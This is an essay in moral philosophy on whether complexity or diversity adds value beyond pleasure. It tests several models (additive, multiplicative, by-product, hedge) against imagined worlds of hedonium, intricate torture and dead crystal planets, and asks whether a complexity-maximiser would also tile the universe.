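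Complex values can lead to a simple future. Suppose that a man has twenty values. He could completely satisfy nineteen with the resources of one galaxy, but the twentieth is pleasure, and he always wants more of it. If he controlled 20 billion galaxies, he might use one for the nineteen values and fill the rest with hedonium. A simple goal can also have complex results. Winning at the board game Go is a simple goal, but people have written very intricate programs to achieve it. A civilisation that wanted only hedonium would still need spacecraft, power stations and defences. Hardly anybody would think that this machinery made up for what the hedonium lacked.

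The man with twenty values ends up with so much hedonium because he adds his values together. The result could be very different if they depended on one another. A separate wiki entry, also called *Complexity of value*, warns that a future that preserved all our values except novelty might consist of people replaying one optimal experience forever. It compares losing one value to dialling one wrong digit of a ten-digit phone number, which doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend. On this view, novelty could be essential even if it is only one good among many.

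### Three worlds to test the idea

Three imaginary worlds help separate the roles complexity might play. One contains a million identical bliss units. Another is as intricate as Earth, with languages, histories and millions of different personalities, but everybody is in agony. The third is a planet with elaborate crystals and storms, but nothing there ever feels anything and nobody will ever visit it. Most critics of wireheading would call the first world disappointing, the second terrible, and the third worth little or nothing.

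If complexity is good in itself, we can add its value to the value of pleasure. As with the bonus for variety, complexity would have to be worth an enormous amount to outweigh the bliss units' pleasure. The torture world would be bad overall, but its intricacy would make it less bad than an equally painful world of identical victims. This seems wrong, since the world's rich history is no consolation to its victims. The dead planet would be good, and enough planets like it could outweigh somebody's misery. A defender could avoid this by giving complexity very little weight, but then complexity could hardly count against hedonium.

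Complexity might instead multiply the value of happiness. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future could be the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. A future of happy, free clones would then be much less valuable than it could be, because it lacked diversity. The same would be true of a future with many kinds of happy engineered drones, presumably because they lacked autonomy.

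The product model makes a single flaw very costly. Suppose there are five factors, each scored from 0 to 1. If all five are 0.9, the future is worth

$$0.9^5\approx 0.59$$

Suppose the value of a future is the product of five factors, each scored from 0 to 1. If four factors score 0.9 and the fifth scores 0.05, the value is only about 0.03, although the average score is 0.73. Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider a case where each factor is independently and equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the expected value of the future is about 0.03, and three-quarters of futures are worth less than 0.034.

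They offer this as a toy model, and it doesn't show that diversity is one of the factors. A total hedonistic utilitarian can also use a product, multiplying the number of minds by their average happiness, and she would not mark the clones down for their lack of diversity.

Mill's account of higher pleasures gives some independent support for multiplying pleasure by complexity. On Hurka's reading, Mill thought that reading poetry has little value without pleasure, and pleasure has little value without a worthwhile activity, but the two together are very valuable. Many people find this plausible for a single life, but it doesn't imply that one person's pleasure is worth more if other people's lives are different from hers.

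Multiplication also has to treat pain carefully. Let $P$ be the total pleasure in a world, $Q$ the total pain, and $C$ its complexity on a scale from 0 to 1. The obvious formula is

$$V=C\,(P-Q)$$

Hedonium scores badly on this formula and the dead planet scores zero, as the critic wanted. But suppose two worlds each contain 1,000 units of pain and no pleasure. An intricate one with $C=0.9$ is worth −900, while a uniform one with $C=0.01$ is worth −10. The formula therefore discounts almost all of the pain when the victims are alike.

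A better version multiplies only the pleasure and counts the pain in full:

$$V=C\,P-Q$$

Both torture worlds are now worth −1,000, and the results for the other two cases are unchanged. But this formula, like the discount for repeated pleasure, can count happy lives that contain a little pain as bad for the world if those lives are too similar.

It also makes small changes in diversity worth a great deal of happiness. Suppose 20 billion galaxies are full of happy people who feel no pain, and $C$ is 0.80. Raising $C$ to 0.81 would justify giving up the happiness in nearly 250 million galaxies. Someone who thinks diversity is essential may accept this, but she would have to tell the people in those galaxies that their happiness was being given up for a slight increase in diversity.

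Complexity could also be only a by-product of pursuing many goods. People who want friendship, knowledge, art and play will usually create a complicated world without trying to. On this view, the bliss units are disappointing because they have no friends and know nothing. The torture world is terrible because of the pain, and the dead planet is worthless unless untouched nature is one of the goods. This explains all three judgements without treating complexity as valuable. However, it gives no reason to object to a million identical planets, each full of friendship and art.

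Finally, variety could be a hedge for people who don't know what is valuable. Suppose a civilisation can build a hundred kinds of mind, only one of which has any value, and has no idea which. If value is proportional to resources, dividing its resources equally among all hundred is no better than picking one at random, because 1% of the possible value for certain is worth the same as a 1% chance of all of it. Sharing the galaxies was no better than tossing a coin for them for the same reason.

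The hedge works better if there are diminishing returns. If the value of the future were the square root of the share of resources that went to the right kind of mind, dividing them equally would give a value of

$$\sqrt{0.01}=0.1$$

compared with an expected value of 0.01 from betting on one kind. Variety is also useful if the civilisation can learn more before it decides. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that the first generation with the power to do so might lock in its values without much reflection. But to avoid this, the civilisation would only need to study a few minds of each kind and leave most of its galaxies unused for the time being. Once it knew the answer, it would have no further reason to keep the other ninety-nine.

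| Role of complexity | Identical bliss units | Intricate torture | Intricate dead planet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good in itself | good, because of the pleasure | less bad than uniform torture | good |
| Multiplies pleasure and pain | worth little | worse than uniform torture | worthless |
| Multiplies pleasure only | worth little | as bad as uniform torture | worthless |
| By-product of many goods | lack most of the goods | terrible, because of the pain | worthless, unless nature is a good |
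| Hedge | deserve some resources | deserves none | may deserve some |

### Would a complexity-maximiser tile too?

Someone who wanted to maximise complexity could avoid filling the universe with copies of one thing only by measuring the complexity of all her planets together. She would still use every galaxy. She would also have a reason to replace existing people with anything more complex that fitted into the same space.

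Minds might not be the most efficient way to produce complexity. Suppose a human-like life uses 100 units of resources and adds 10 units of complexity, while a small block of crystal with its own intricate pattern uses 1 unit and adds 5. With 1,000,000 units of resources, someone maximising complexity could produce 100,000 units from people or 5,000,000 from crystals. She would fill the universe with crystals, all different and none able to feel anything. A critic who finds hedonium repugnant should find this worse, because hedonium at least contains pleasure.

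If complexity only multiplies pleasure, she has to make minds that enjoy themselves, and she would again look for the differences that took the fewest resources to produce and still counted under her measure. With a good measure, the minds might differ in what they understood and loved. But they could still have much the same lives from day to day, and she would have no reason to vary anything the measure didn't cover.

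A follower of Nozick can object to tiling on the grounds that a million copies of a civilisation don't form a diverse whole, but only if the copies are connected in some way, since unconnected parts don't form a whole at all. If the expansion of the universe eventually separates distant groups of galaxies so completely that no signal can pass between them, it is hard to see how they could work together as the cells of a body do. Unless a plan made in advance unified them, each group would then be a separate whole, and there would be no larger whole that their sameness could make less valuable. If she added up the value of the separate groups, she would do best to find the most valuable arrangement for one group and repeat it in all the others. To object, she would have to think it bad that two civilisations are alike even though neither could ever find out that the other exists.
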